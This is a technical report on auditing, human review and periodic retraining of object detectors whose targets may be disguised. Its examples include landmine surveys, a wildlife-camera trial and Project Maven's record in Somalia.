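A change in 0.5% of the images can shift D by at most 0.005, however strange the disguised targets look. With 10,000 images in each batch, D must reach about 0.019 to be significant at the 5% level, even if the program tests only one number per image. For a difference of 0.005 to be significant, each batch would need nearly 150,000 images. With batches that large, the test would also react to trivial differences in light or season. DataEval's documentation describes this general problem with large batches.

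Looking for individual strange images avoids this dilution but produces many false leads. If a program flags 2% of ordinary images and half of the disguised ones, reviewers get 25 disguised targets among 224 flagged images. The program will flag fewer targets when the camouflage is good, because they look like ordinary ground. Camouflage gives an image-quality monitor nothing to detect, since a photograph of a vehicle under netting can be perfectly sharp. A network that has learned how recall varies with blur and noise will probably predict the recall typical of clear images.

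A drop in the number of alerts isn't enough to show that the detector has got worse, since there may only be fewer targets. Box stability and confidence scores aren't reliable signs either, because the remaining boxes may be as stable as before and have confidence scores as high.

### The cost of a random audit

In a random audit, people label a random sample of images without seeing the detector's output, and then count how many of the targets they found the detector also found. To estimate a recall near p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the audit needs about

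n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

targets. For a recall near 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. If 1% of the images contain one target each, people have to label about 24,600 images to find that many. At five seconds per image, this takes 34 hours.

| Margin | Targets needed | Images if 1% contain a target | Images if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 6,200 | 62,000 |
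| 5 points | 246 | 24,600 | 246,000 |
| 3 points | 683 | 68,300 | 683,000 |

The formula assumes independent images. A hundred frames of the same mine give little more information than one frame, so the sample should cover many sites and days.

Noticing a collapse in recall requires far fewer images than measuring recall precisely. Suppose recall is normally 90% and the team raises an alarm if the detector finds 14 or fewer of 20 targets. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 1% of audits and catch a fall to 45% more than 99% of the time, but it would detect a fall to 80% only about one time in five. Finding 20 targets means labelling about 2,000 images, which takes just under three hours.

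People also miss targets, which makes the measured recall too high. In an audit, a mine that both the labeller and the detector miss is left out of the recall calculation. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes how researchers rechecked the labels of COCO photographs and added small objects that the original labels lacked. The score of one detector, Grounding DINO, fell from 56.9% to 52.1%, mainly because its measured recall was lower with the new labels.

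### Sampling by score

Most images sampled at random are empty and get a very low score, so a team can save labour by sampling more heavily from images likely to contain targets. Suppose there are 100,000 images with 1,000 targets, and recall is 80%. The team groups the images by the highest score in each one and labels a different share of each group.

| Highest score in image | Images | Targets | Images labelled | Targets expected in sample |
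|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the alert threshold | 1,790 | 800 | 500 | 223 |
| Just below it | 5,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Very low | 93,210 | 50 | 2,000 | 1 |

Each target found must then be weighted by the number of images its own image represents. A target in the middle group counts as five, and one in the very low group counts as about 47. The estimated recall is 800 / (800 + 150 + 47), or 80%. With 3,500 labels, the margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 13 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain random sample would need roughly 7,900 images to reach the same 9-point margin.

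Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the very low group, where finding no target would raise the estimate to 84% and finding three would lower it to 73%. An audit that skips this group and labels only alerts and near misses can miss a large fall in recall. If an opponent disguises half of all the targets and their scores drop to almost nothing, 400 targets remain above the threshold and 75 just below it. This partial audit would still give an estimate of 400/475, or 84%, although true recall has fallen to 40%. In the full audit, the 2,000 very low images would contain about 11 targets instead of one, which would be a clear warning if the labellers can recognise them.

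### Evidence from outside the images

When a disguise fools people as well as the detector, the team needs evidence that does not depend on the same photographs, which another sensor can provide. If radar and ground checks confirm 80 vehicles in an area and the camera's detector found 36 of them, its recall on those vehicles is 45%. The figure is reliable only if the two sensors miss different targets, because netting that hides a vehicle from both makes the camera's recall look better than it is.

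Reports from the ground work the same way. Deminers who clear a field after a drone survey can compare each mine they dig up with the detector's output, and a driver's report of a near collision can reveal a pedestrian that the detector missed. Such reports often come late and are not a random sample. Deminers who search only where the detector raised an alert will never find the mines it missed, so they also need to search some ground without alerts.

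Planted test targets are the most direct check. A team places inert mines or real vehicles at recorded positions, disguises some of them, and runs the normal survey. Because the team knows where the targets are, it can count missed targets that no labeller would see. Planting also avoids searching through empty images, and 246 planted targets give the same margin of error as 24,600 random images. With 50 targets, a measured recall of 80% is consistent with a true recall of roughly 67% to 89%.

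The team should score bare and disguised targets separately and repeat the test as seasons change. If the detector does as well as before on bare targets but worse on disguised ones, the disguise is the likely cause. The team should also copy new disguises as soon as anyone finds them in the field.

### Choosing the alarm level

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days produces about 18 false alarms a year. If each leads to a 2,000-image audit, people spend about 50 hours a year checking them. If there are also two real declines a year and the monitor catches both, only one alarm in ten is genuine, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Lowering the rate to 0.5% leaves about two false alarms a year, but the monitor then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so it detects real declines later.

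Harmless shifts add to the false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing monitors for reacting to such shifts, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off only when a model's errors rise too far above their level before deployment. DataEval makes one of its tests less sensitive by treating any batch of more than 75 images as if it had 75. The average must then shift by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. This prevents alarms over trivial differences, but it makes the test even less likely to detect a disguise on 0.5% of the images.

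The right level depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Rahman and colleagues gave their detector one point for a correct result, took away half a point for an error and gave nothing when it handed over to a more capable system. With those values, the detector should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below one in three. With a nine-point penalty for errors, which might suit a case where a missed mine can kill someone, the detector should hand over whenever that chance is below 90%.

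Even a very sensitive alarm will not catch a disguise that leaves the monitored numbers unchanged. Where opponents may hide targets, the team should run audits and planted tests on a fixed schedule, even if no alarm has sounded. It should choose the interval based on how long it can tolerate an unnoticed fall in recall. If the team tests every four weeks, a disguise that appears just after one test can go unnoticed for almost a month.

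## Using human reviewers to correct the detector

When an audit or a planted test reveals a decline in the detector's performance, people can correct its output until a better version is ready. In this human-in-the-loop correction, reviewers confirm or reject alerts, decide cases that the detector passes to them, and label images for the next model. Each of these three jobs corrects a different kind of error, so a team that does only one may have less protection than it thinks.

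### Three jobs for a reviewer

A reviewer who checks alerts corrects false alarms by accepting or rejecting each image with a box that scored above the threshold. The reviewer needs to see the object at full resolution, its surroundings and, for video, the seconds before and after. The display must also leave visible the details needed to judge the alert. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) that one early question in Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, was whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

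Reviewers can also recover targets that the detector narrowly missed by checking images that score just below the alert threshold, say between 0.2 and 0.5. They must decide whether there is a target at all, so extra evidence is useful, such as earlier photographs of the same spot or an image from another sensor. They should also be able to answer "cannot tell", which may be a reason to send someone to look.

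A person who labels images for the next model draws a box around every target, including those the detector missed. They need time to search the whole image, and they need written rules, for example on how much of a half-buried mine the box should cover. The labels do not change the current output, but a model trained on them may stop repeating an error. A second person should check the labels, since the original labels of the Italian mine images had only 51% recall.

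### The limit on recall when people see only alerts

In the earlier example, after conditions changed, the detector found 50 of the 100 targets in 10,000 images and raised 297 false alerts. Perfect reviewers would reject all 297 and raise precision from 14% to 100%. Recall would stay at 50%, because the other 50 targets are in the 9,653 images that raised no alert, and nobody reviews those.

Suppose the reviewers also check 200 of those unflagged images at random. They can expect to find 200 × 50/9,653 targets, or about one, with a 35% chance of finding none. To find half of the missed targets this way, they would have to check about 4,800 images.

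Reviewing the images that the detector hands over is more efficient if the missed targets have middling scores. For example, the 500 highest-scoring images below the threshold might contain 20 of the 50 missed targets. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and spend five seconds on each image.

| What people check | Images | Time | Targets found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 347 | 29 minutes | 50 | 50% |
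| Alerts and 200 random others | 547 | 46 minutes | about 51 | 51% |
| Alerts and 500 handed-over images | 847 | 71 minutes | 70 | 70% |
| Every image | 10,000 | 14 hours | 100 | 100% |

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If a is the share of targets that raise an alert, b the share in handed-over images, and c and d the shares of each that reviewers recognise, then

final recall = ac + bd

With a = 0.5, b = 0.2, c = 0.95 and d = 0.8, final recall is 63.5%. More careful reviewers could raise it to 70% at most. If an opponent finds a disguise that pushes the scores of the 20 handed-over targets close to zero, b falls to 0 and recall falls to 47.5%, even though the reviewers work as well as before.

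The training data has the same gap. Reviewers who check the 347 alerts label 50 targets and 297 false alarms. The next model can learn from these labels to ignore stones that the old one mistook for mines, but it gets no examples of the 50 targets that the old one missed. The damage is worse if the team assumes that every unflagged image is empty, because the missed targets then enter the training set as background and training penalises the new model for finding them.

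### Choosing which images to label

Nobody can label every image, so teams often use active learning, in which a program chooses the images whose labels are likely to improve the next model most. The commonest rule is to choose by uncertainty. For a classifier that gives class k the probability p_k, a simple measure is

u = 1 − max_k p_k

An image with probabilities of 0.50 for boar, 0.45 for deer and 0.05 for fox has an uncertainty of 0.50, while one with 0.98 for boar has an uncertainty of 0.02. The program sends the first to a person and skips the second, so people don't have to label thousands of clear pictures of the same common animal. A detector's scores are most uncertain near 0.5.

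However, it overlooks confident errors. A pale stone that scores 0.95 as a mine and a vehicle under netting that scores 0.01 would both go unreviewed, because neither score indicates doubt. In the example, a team that labels the 500 doubtful images finds only 20 of the 50 missed targets. Choosing the next batch in the same way will probably leave out targets similar to the other 30.

A common safeguard is to have reviewers label some random images, but this yields few examples of missed targets. A hundred random images from the remaining 9,153 would contain a third of a target on average, so random labelling is better for measuring the problem than for fixing it. Better sources of missed targets are planted targets, reports from the ground and images for which a second sensor gives a different result. A program can also select images unlike those in the training set, which helps with strange-looking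 disguises but much less with good camouflage.

### A wildlife-camera trial in Mozambique

In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this division of labour on 630,544 images from 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park. Their model was a classifier that assigned each image a single species or other category. They trained it on 26 categories, then gave it a second group of images with 41 categories to simulate the arrival of a new season's pictures. The team used the model's confident answers as labels, had people label the remaining images, and retrained the model on both sets of labels.

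The team measured confidence by energy instead of the usual class probabilities. A classifier first gives each class a raw output f_k, then converts these outputs to probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Raw outputs of 10 and 7 give the first class a probability of 0.95, and so do outputs of 2 and −1. Energy, in its simplest form, is

E = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

The energy is about −10 in the first case and −2 in the second. A high energy means the image does not strongly match any known class, even if it matches one class much better than the others. The team also tuned the model to give high energy to images from 14 rare categories left out of the main training.

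| Images and measure | Accepted without review | Accuracy of accepted answers | Images of new categories sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, class probabilities | 80.9% | 91.5% | 59.3% |
| First group, energy | 79.5% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Second group, energy | 78.7% | 92.4% | 75.7% |

With nearly the same amount of human work, the energy measure caught far more images of new categories. The 90.1% figure is probably too high, because it comes from the same 14 categories the team used for tuning. For the 15 categories that were new in the second group, the figure was 75.7%, so the model confidently misnamed about a quarter of those images.

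People labelled 21.3% of the images in the second group. The retrained model averaged 77.2% accuracy across categories, compared with 75.8% for ordinary retraining with human labels on every image. Miao and colleagues also used training methods that help with rare species, so this difference does not establish that fewer labels are better. They split the images between the two groups at random, so the second group contained new species but no new season or background.

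A later set of 623,333 images from the same park was a more realistic test. The model again answered 78.7% of them confidently. The team estimates that an expert needs about 200 working days to label a million images, so having experts label only the images without confident answers cuts the work from about 125 days to 27. Two experts then checked 1,000 randomly chosen confident answers and found 88.6% of them correct. At that rate, about 56,000 of the 490,000 accepted images have wrong labels. No reviewer would normally see these images, and retraining would treat their labels as correct. The researchers recommend regular random checks of the confident answers to limit these errors.

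The later images also included two species the model had never seen, African wild dogs and leopards. The program sent 20 of the 24 wild dog images and 4 of the 5 leopard images to human reviewers. Four images are enough for an ecologist who wants to know whether leopards have returned. But a mine-clearance team needs to find every mine, and one confident error by the model may leave one in the ground.

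When the model's confident answers disagreed with volunteers' labels, experts found that the model was usually right. In one picture, volunteers had recorded a warthog where there was only a vervet monkey. Confident disagreements are therefore worth checking, because they can reveal errors by either the model or the volunteers. The trial did not involve bounding boxes or deliberate concealment, so its accuracy figures may not carry over to a detector whose targets hide.

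### Reviewers miss rare targets

People who search images for rare targets miss many that they would find if targets were common. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a task similar to checking baggage X-rays. They called the participants' performance "disturbingly inaccurate" when the tools were rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage task quadrupled the miss rate.

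Reviewers are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A new disguise is very rare at first, so reviewers may miss it even while they reliably find familiar targets.

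In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined results from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They separated how well people distinguish targets from other objects from how much evidence people require before answering "present". Rarity had almost no effect on the ability to distinguish targets (a standardised difference of 0.13, which could easily be chance), but it made people much more reluctant to answer "present" (a difference of 1.80). The 1.80 figure may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Telling people after every image whether they were right made them even more reluctant to answer "present", probably because most of that feedback confirms that an image was empty.

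In the 10,000-image example, 14% of the alerts contain a target, compared with 0.5% of the unflagged images. The rarity of targets will therefore affect reviewers most when they search the unflagged images, which contain all the targets the detector missed.

Inserting known targets can help reviewers find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in displays, 10% of which contained a T. When they added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the task, the students found more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the inserted targets. Eye tracking suggested that people became better at looking towards objects that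 shared features with the inserted targets. A mine-clearance team that adds only images of uncovered mines to its review queue may therefore do little to help reviewers find mines under vegetation.

Airport security already inserts artificial threats into X-ray images, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed, including showing people which areas they have not looked at, filming them while they search and making them wait before answering. Having two people search each image has produced mixed results. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not find more cancers than having two people read each scan.

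### Reviewers trust wrong suggestions

When reviewers see a machine's answer first, they may accept it even if the image contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

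| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making them all correct at first and then wrong 30% of the time. That pattern may not match any real product, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

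Studies in other fields have found similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes how clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recounts a study of fingerprint examiners, who work from a list of possible matches ranked by software. Researchers secretly shuffled the lists, and the examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first.

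Reviewers don't always change their minds because they trust an AI too much. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

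When software draws boxes on images before people label them, the reviewers may accept wrong boxes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes such a system for finding signs of diabetic eye disease. Its designers made wrong boxes quick to delete and required two clinicians to review flagged cases. They left the false-confirmation rate, which is the share of wrong boxes that clinicians accept, for future study.

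A team can measure how often reviewers accept false alerts by mixing known false alerts into the review queue. If reviewers in the 10,000-image example accept every true alert and 20% of the 297 false ones, 59 false alerts remain and precision is 46%, instead of the 100% it would be if they rejected every false alert. For important decisions, reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the detector's.

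Reviewers may also trust the detector when it raises no alert. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for judging clinical AI, suggests that clinicians take the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe, and do so more as they come to trust the system. This is a hypothesis, not a measured effect. If it is right, a detector with very few false alarms could discourage reviewers from searching the images where it has missed something.

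### Officers checking Maven's detections

Project Maven's first reviewers did not trust it enough to use it. The early software examined each video frame separately, so its marks flickered as it found and lost an object. Manson told Hendrix that it also picked up everything, and analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it. A Maven worker then joined them and helped adjust the display. Opinions began to change when the software found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Even so, Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of the software's detections at that stage were wrong.

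Later users approved detections much faster. One officer described to Manson a quick rhythm of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Fast approval fits the experiments on undue trust, but it would also be reasonable if nearly all the detections were obviously correct. To decide between these explanations, an evaluator would need to know how many wrong detections the officer saw and how many of those the officer rejected. Manson's account gives neither number, so it justifies testing reviewers but doesn't prove that they failed.

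Confirming that a detection is correct also does not settle whether an attack is justified. Shabibi describes a 2019 US raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, so a reviewer asked only to confirm the bounding box would have accepted it, even though the box contained no information about who was inside the vehicle.

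### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi looked for evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm and found none, in an investigation that The Intercept published in November 2026 with Airwars, a group that records such harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) focuses on Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars's counts of civilian deaths for the two years on either side of that date.

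| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths accompanied the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to the number of strikes, since its aims included finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

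However, other changes could explain both increases. The Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and relaxed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Intercept (2020) dates the looser rules to March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under those rules. The "after" period includes the time when analysts had switched Maven off. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to isolate Maven's effect.

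The two sides also disagree about the number of deaths. In early 2020, US Africa Command accepted that its strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and her four-year-old daughter killed in an April 2018 strike. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the people watching live drone video before the strike mistook the pair for one adult man.

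Maven's supporters argue that better software would prevent such mistakes. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance to the project for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. Maven played no part in that strike. Another member argued that an algorithm would have prevented a 2011 attack on friendly forces by recognising patterns that people had missed. Palantir, which makes Maven's main software platform, told Shabibi and Airwars that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

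A detector could plausibly detect a civilian whom tired analysts overlook, as Maven did with the person in the bushes. But the supporters' examples are guesses about what Maven would have done in strikes where nobody used it. Testing their claim would require the Pentagon to release records of comparable strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules of engagement, including the detections that reviewers rejected.

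## Retraining at intervals

Reviewers can correct a detector's output, but the detector keeps making the same mistakes, so they have to correct them again every day. To stop the detector from making an error, a team has to train a new version on examples of it. Periodic retraining means doing this on a schedule or when an event triggers it. The team has to fix new errors without bringing back old ones and decide how long to wait between versions.

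### From failures to a candidate

Suppose a mine-clearance team has a detector trained on 30,000 images and discovers that it misses mines under dry grass. Over a month, the team collects 1,500 images of dry grass. The detector missed a mine in 600 of them, and the other 900 show false alarms or empty grass. Most of the missed mines were planted as tests or found by deminers.

The team labels the new images and sets aside all 300 from two of the sites for testing, which leaves 1,200 for training. If the training program pooled these with the 30,000 old images, they would make up less than 4% of the collection and might have little effect. The program can instead draw a quarter of its training images from the new ones, so that each new image appears about eight times as often as an old one. With much more repetition, the detector might memorise those particular patches of grass.

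The trained model is a candidate to replace the one in service. The team runs both on the same test images, with each threshold set to give the same number of false alarms per image. Otherwise a candidate that merely raised more alerts would look better. The results might look like this:

| Recall | Model in service | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Original test sites | 90% | 88% |
| Withheld sites with dry grass | 35% | 70% |

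Someone then has to decide whether a gain of 35 points on dry grass justifies a loss of two points elsewhere. The team should keep the old model and the exact list of training images so that it can switch back if the new model performs worse than expected.

### Forgetting, and why old images limit it

The two-point drop in this example is a mild case of forgetting. If all the training images show dry grass, a change that improves detection on grass but ruins it on gravel still lowers the training loss, because the loss is calculated only on images of grass.

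A detector retrained only on new classes can completely forget the old ones. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (2025) trained a YOLO detector on one set of classes, then continued training it on images labelled only with new classes. The detector scored 72.8 out of 100 on the new classes and 0.0 on the old ones. Old targets left unlabelled in the new images make forgetting worse, because training treats them as background.

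Replay limits forgetting by mixing a sample of old images, with their labels, into the new training set. The program then minimises the loss over the old and new images together. If the sample includes images of gravel, a change that ruins detection on gravel raises the loss on those images, so the program tends to avoid it. The sample can be fairly small because it only has to represent the old conditions.

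Teams that cannot keep old images can use distillation. A frozen copy of the old model processes the new images, and training penalises the new model when its output for the old classes differs from the copy's. In the same YOLO test, distillation alone kept the score on the old classes at 72.7, and adding replay raised it only to 73.5. Replay helped more in a longer test that added new classes several times in a row, raising the score on old classes from 56.4 to 69.0 but lowering the score on new classes from 39.0 to 34.2. The researchers consider the longer tests relevant where new images contain none of the old objects, because the frozen copy's output then carries little information about the old classes.

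Distillation did much worse in *Latent Replay Detection* (2026), which tested very small detectors for microcontrollers. Plain further training caused 85.3% forgetting by the paper's measure. Distillation reduced this only to 72.1%, while two methods that replayed stored examples reduced it to 54.2% and 48.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the YOLO scores because they come from a different design and a much weaker detector, but replay protected better than distillation in both cases.

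The old images to replay can also be chosen deliberately. *Learning on the Fly* (2026), a study of drones that learn five kinds of indoor object one after another, compared several rules for doing this. The simplest picks old images at random. Another runs the current detector on up to 800 old images and replays the 200 with the lowest recall. A third favours images on which recall has dropped since the detector first learned them. The old images already have labels, so checking recall takes computing time but no extra human work. In the mine example, these checks would shift replay towards gravel images if the candidate had got worse on gravel.

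Retraining doesn't always make a detector forget what it learned before. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) describes a YOLOv8 detector that learned to find kinds of fruit without replay and lost almost no performance on COCO's everyday objects. A team therefore has to measure forgetting on its own old test sites rather than infer it from someone else's result.

Replay can also preserve outdated labels. If a vehicle variant now belongs in a different class, old images with the old label train the candidate to misclassify it. The team has to relabel or remove these images before mixing in the old data.

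### Full retraining and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training the model in service for a short time. Full retraining starts again from the original pretrained network and uses all the images, old and new.

Fine-tuning requires far less computation than full retraining. If the mine team retrains on all 31,200 images with 100 passes, the program processes about 3.1 million images. If the team fine-tunes on the 1,200 new images plus 5% of the old ones, with 20 passes, the program processes 54,000, or less than 2% as many.

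Full retraining usually gives the better detector. *Learning on the Fly* treats joint training on all the data as the upper bound for the other methods it compares, and the distillation methods in *Teach YOLO to Remember* still performed worse than joint training. Full retraining also starts afresh each time, so it avoids the small losses in performance that fine-tuning carries from one version to the next. But it requires the old images and labels, which a team may have lost or may have no right to keep.

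For a small detector, labelling and testing often take days while training takes only hours, so fine-tuning saves little of the total time. A team that has its old images should therefore prefer full retraining. Fine-tuning with replay makes more sense for an urgent correction, which the team can include in the next full version.

### Calculating an interval

Updating too often wastes money, while updating too rarely leaves an outdated model in service. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) frames this as a choice at each step between a staleness cost for keeping the old model and a retraining cost for replacing it. The best plan minimizes the total of the two over time.

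A simple version gives a formula. Assume that an update removes the accumulated loss, and that the daily loss then grows by a each day. After s days the loss is as per day, and over t days it adds up to about at²/2. An update costs C. Dividing the total by t gives the average daily cost:

C/t + at/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/t² + a/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

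t = √(2C/a)

If an update costs 20,000 and the daily loss grows by 100 a day, then t = √400, or 20 days.

| Days between updates | Update cost per day | Average daily loss | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 250 | 4,250 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 222 | 4,500 | 4,722 |
| 180 | 111 | 9,000 | 9,111 |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. Halving or doubling it raises the daily cost by only a quarter, so rough estimates of C and a are good enough. C should include labelling, testing and deployment as well as computing. To estimate a, the team can run several old versions on recent labelled images and see how quickly errors increase with a version's age. Putting a price on those errors is much harder, particularly when an error may leave a mine in the ground.

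The formula also ignores the time needed to make an update. If labelling, training and testing take d days, every new version is d days out of date when it enters service. This delay adds a × d to the daily cost but doesn't change the best interval. With a = 100 and a delay of ten days, the extra cost is 1,000 a day, as much as the updates cost.

Sometimes no update is worthwhile. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, prove that over T periods the cheapest plan contains at most

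T − √(α/L)

updates. Here α is the cost of one update divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period, and L is the most that the error rate can differ between models trained one period apart. Take T = 12 months and L = 0.01. If an update costs half as much as a month of wrong answers, α is 0.5 and the limit is 4.9, so no more than four updates can be worthwhile. If an update costs twice as much as such a month, the result is below zero, and the team should keep the model it has.

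### Schedules, triggers and forecasts

A schedule updates the model at set times, regardless of how well it is performing. A trigger starts an update when errors or drift pass some limit. Published comparisons do not consistently show the expected benefits of triggers, which are fewer wasted updates and faster responses.

*When to Retrain* (2026) compared these policies on artificial data streams, allowing each a limited number of updates. The table shows average accuracy after the data changed.

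| When the policy retrains | One sudden change | Recurring changes |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.560 |
| When errors pass a limit | 0.618 | 0.601 |
| When a drift test signals a change | 0.614 | 0.578 |

The schedule did about nine points better after a sudden change, the situation triggers are meant for. One possible reason is that few examples of the new conditions exist just after the change, so an immediate update learns mostly from old data. When conditions switched back and forth, the triggers had higher averages, but the differences could have been due to chance. On LUFlow, a collection of network-traffic records, the schedule reached 0.884 after a sudden change, compared with 0.780 for the error limit and 0.618 for the drift test. The LUFlow comparison used only three streams.

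Regol and colleagues found the opposite. They scored retraining methods by combining errors with a penalty for updates, averaged over a range of penalties, so lower scores are better. A schedule tuned on past data did slightly worse than ADWIN, a standard drift test, on six of seven datasets, and the gap was never much more than 6%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera images, the schedule scored 3.75 and ADWIN scored 3.74.

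The researchers' method scored 3.05, better than both, while a plan made with perfect knowledge of the future scored 2.50. The method predicts how accurate each present and future model would be in each coming period, based on how the accuracy of a few earlier models has changed over time. It retrains only if the expected saving remains under cautious assumptions about the prediction's error. The wildlife result comes from three trials with classifiers, so the size of the effect is uncertain for a detector.

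A drift test alone is a poor guide to when to retrain, because it detects changes in the data but doesn't account for the cost of an update. In a test on electricity prices, when that cost was high, the ideal plan never retrained, but the drift test ADWIN retrained once on average. When the cost was low, the ideal plan retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, while ADWIN again retrained once and reached 70%.

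Both studies used data that already had correct labels. Without labels, operators often cannot calculate the error rate that would trigger retraining. This favours retraining on a schedule, with triggers as a supplement.

### When a disguise appears overnight

The interval formula assumes that losses grow slowly and steadily, as they might when vegetation changes or a camera lens ages. A new disguise can cause a large loss on its first day. Suppose it adds 5,000 a day to the losses of the team with the 20-day schedule. If it appears at a random time, the next update is ten days away on average, and the disguise costs 50,000 in the meantime. An extra update costs 20,000, so waiting is more expensive than updating early. An opponent who adopts the disguise just after an update can use it for the full 20 days before the next one.

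The extra update helps only if the team has noticed the disguise and has images of it. Drift monitors may not react to the disguise, so the trigger has to come from a planted test, another sensor or a report from the ground. If nobody has found the disguise, the scheduled update won't teach the detector to recognize it either.

It is sensible to retrain on a schedule to keep up with gradual change, and to hold people, images and computing time in reserve for an unscheduled update when someone finds a new disguise. The team can then photograph copies of the disguise on several kinds of ground instead of waiting for more examples from the field. The correction may not last, since opponents can change the disguise again.

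### Four quarterly updates in 2025

Few public studies measure how much repeated updates help against targets that keep changing. One of the most detailed is *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), which updated two classifiers, RINE and SPAI, that judge whether an image is real or AI-generated.

Detecting AI-generated images is only analogous to detecting concealed targets. Each new image generator leaves different traces, so a detector trained on older generators misses its output, much as it would miss a new disguise. But most developers of generators are trying to make better pictures, not to evade detectors such as RINE or SPAI. Someone who tests each new disguise against the detector could be considerably harder to keep up with.

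The researchers collected new examples in two ways. First, they used software to search fact-checking articles for images that had circulated online, which selected 2,884. People checked 300 of these and found that about 92% of the automatic labels were right. Second, the researchers made 5,439 images with 19 recent generators, at most 305 from each, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They paired the generated images with similar real photographs and added a replay sample of 5% of the earlier data.

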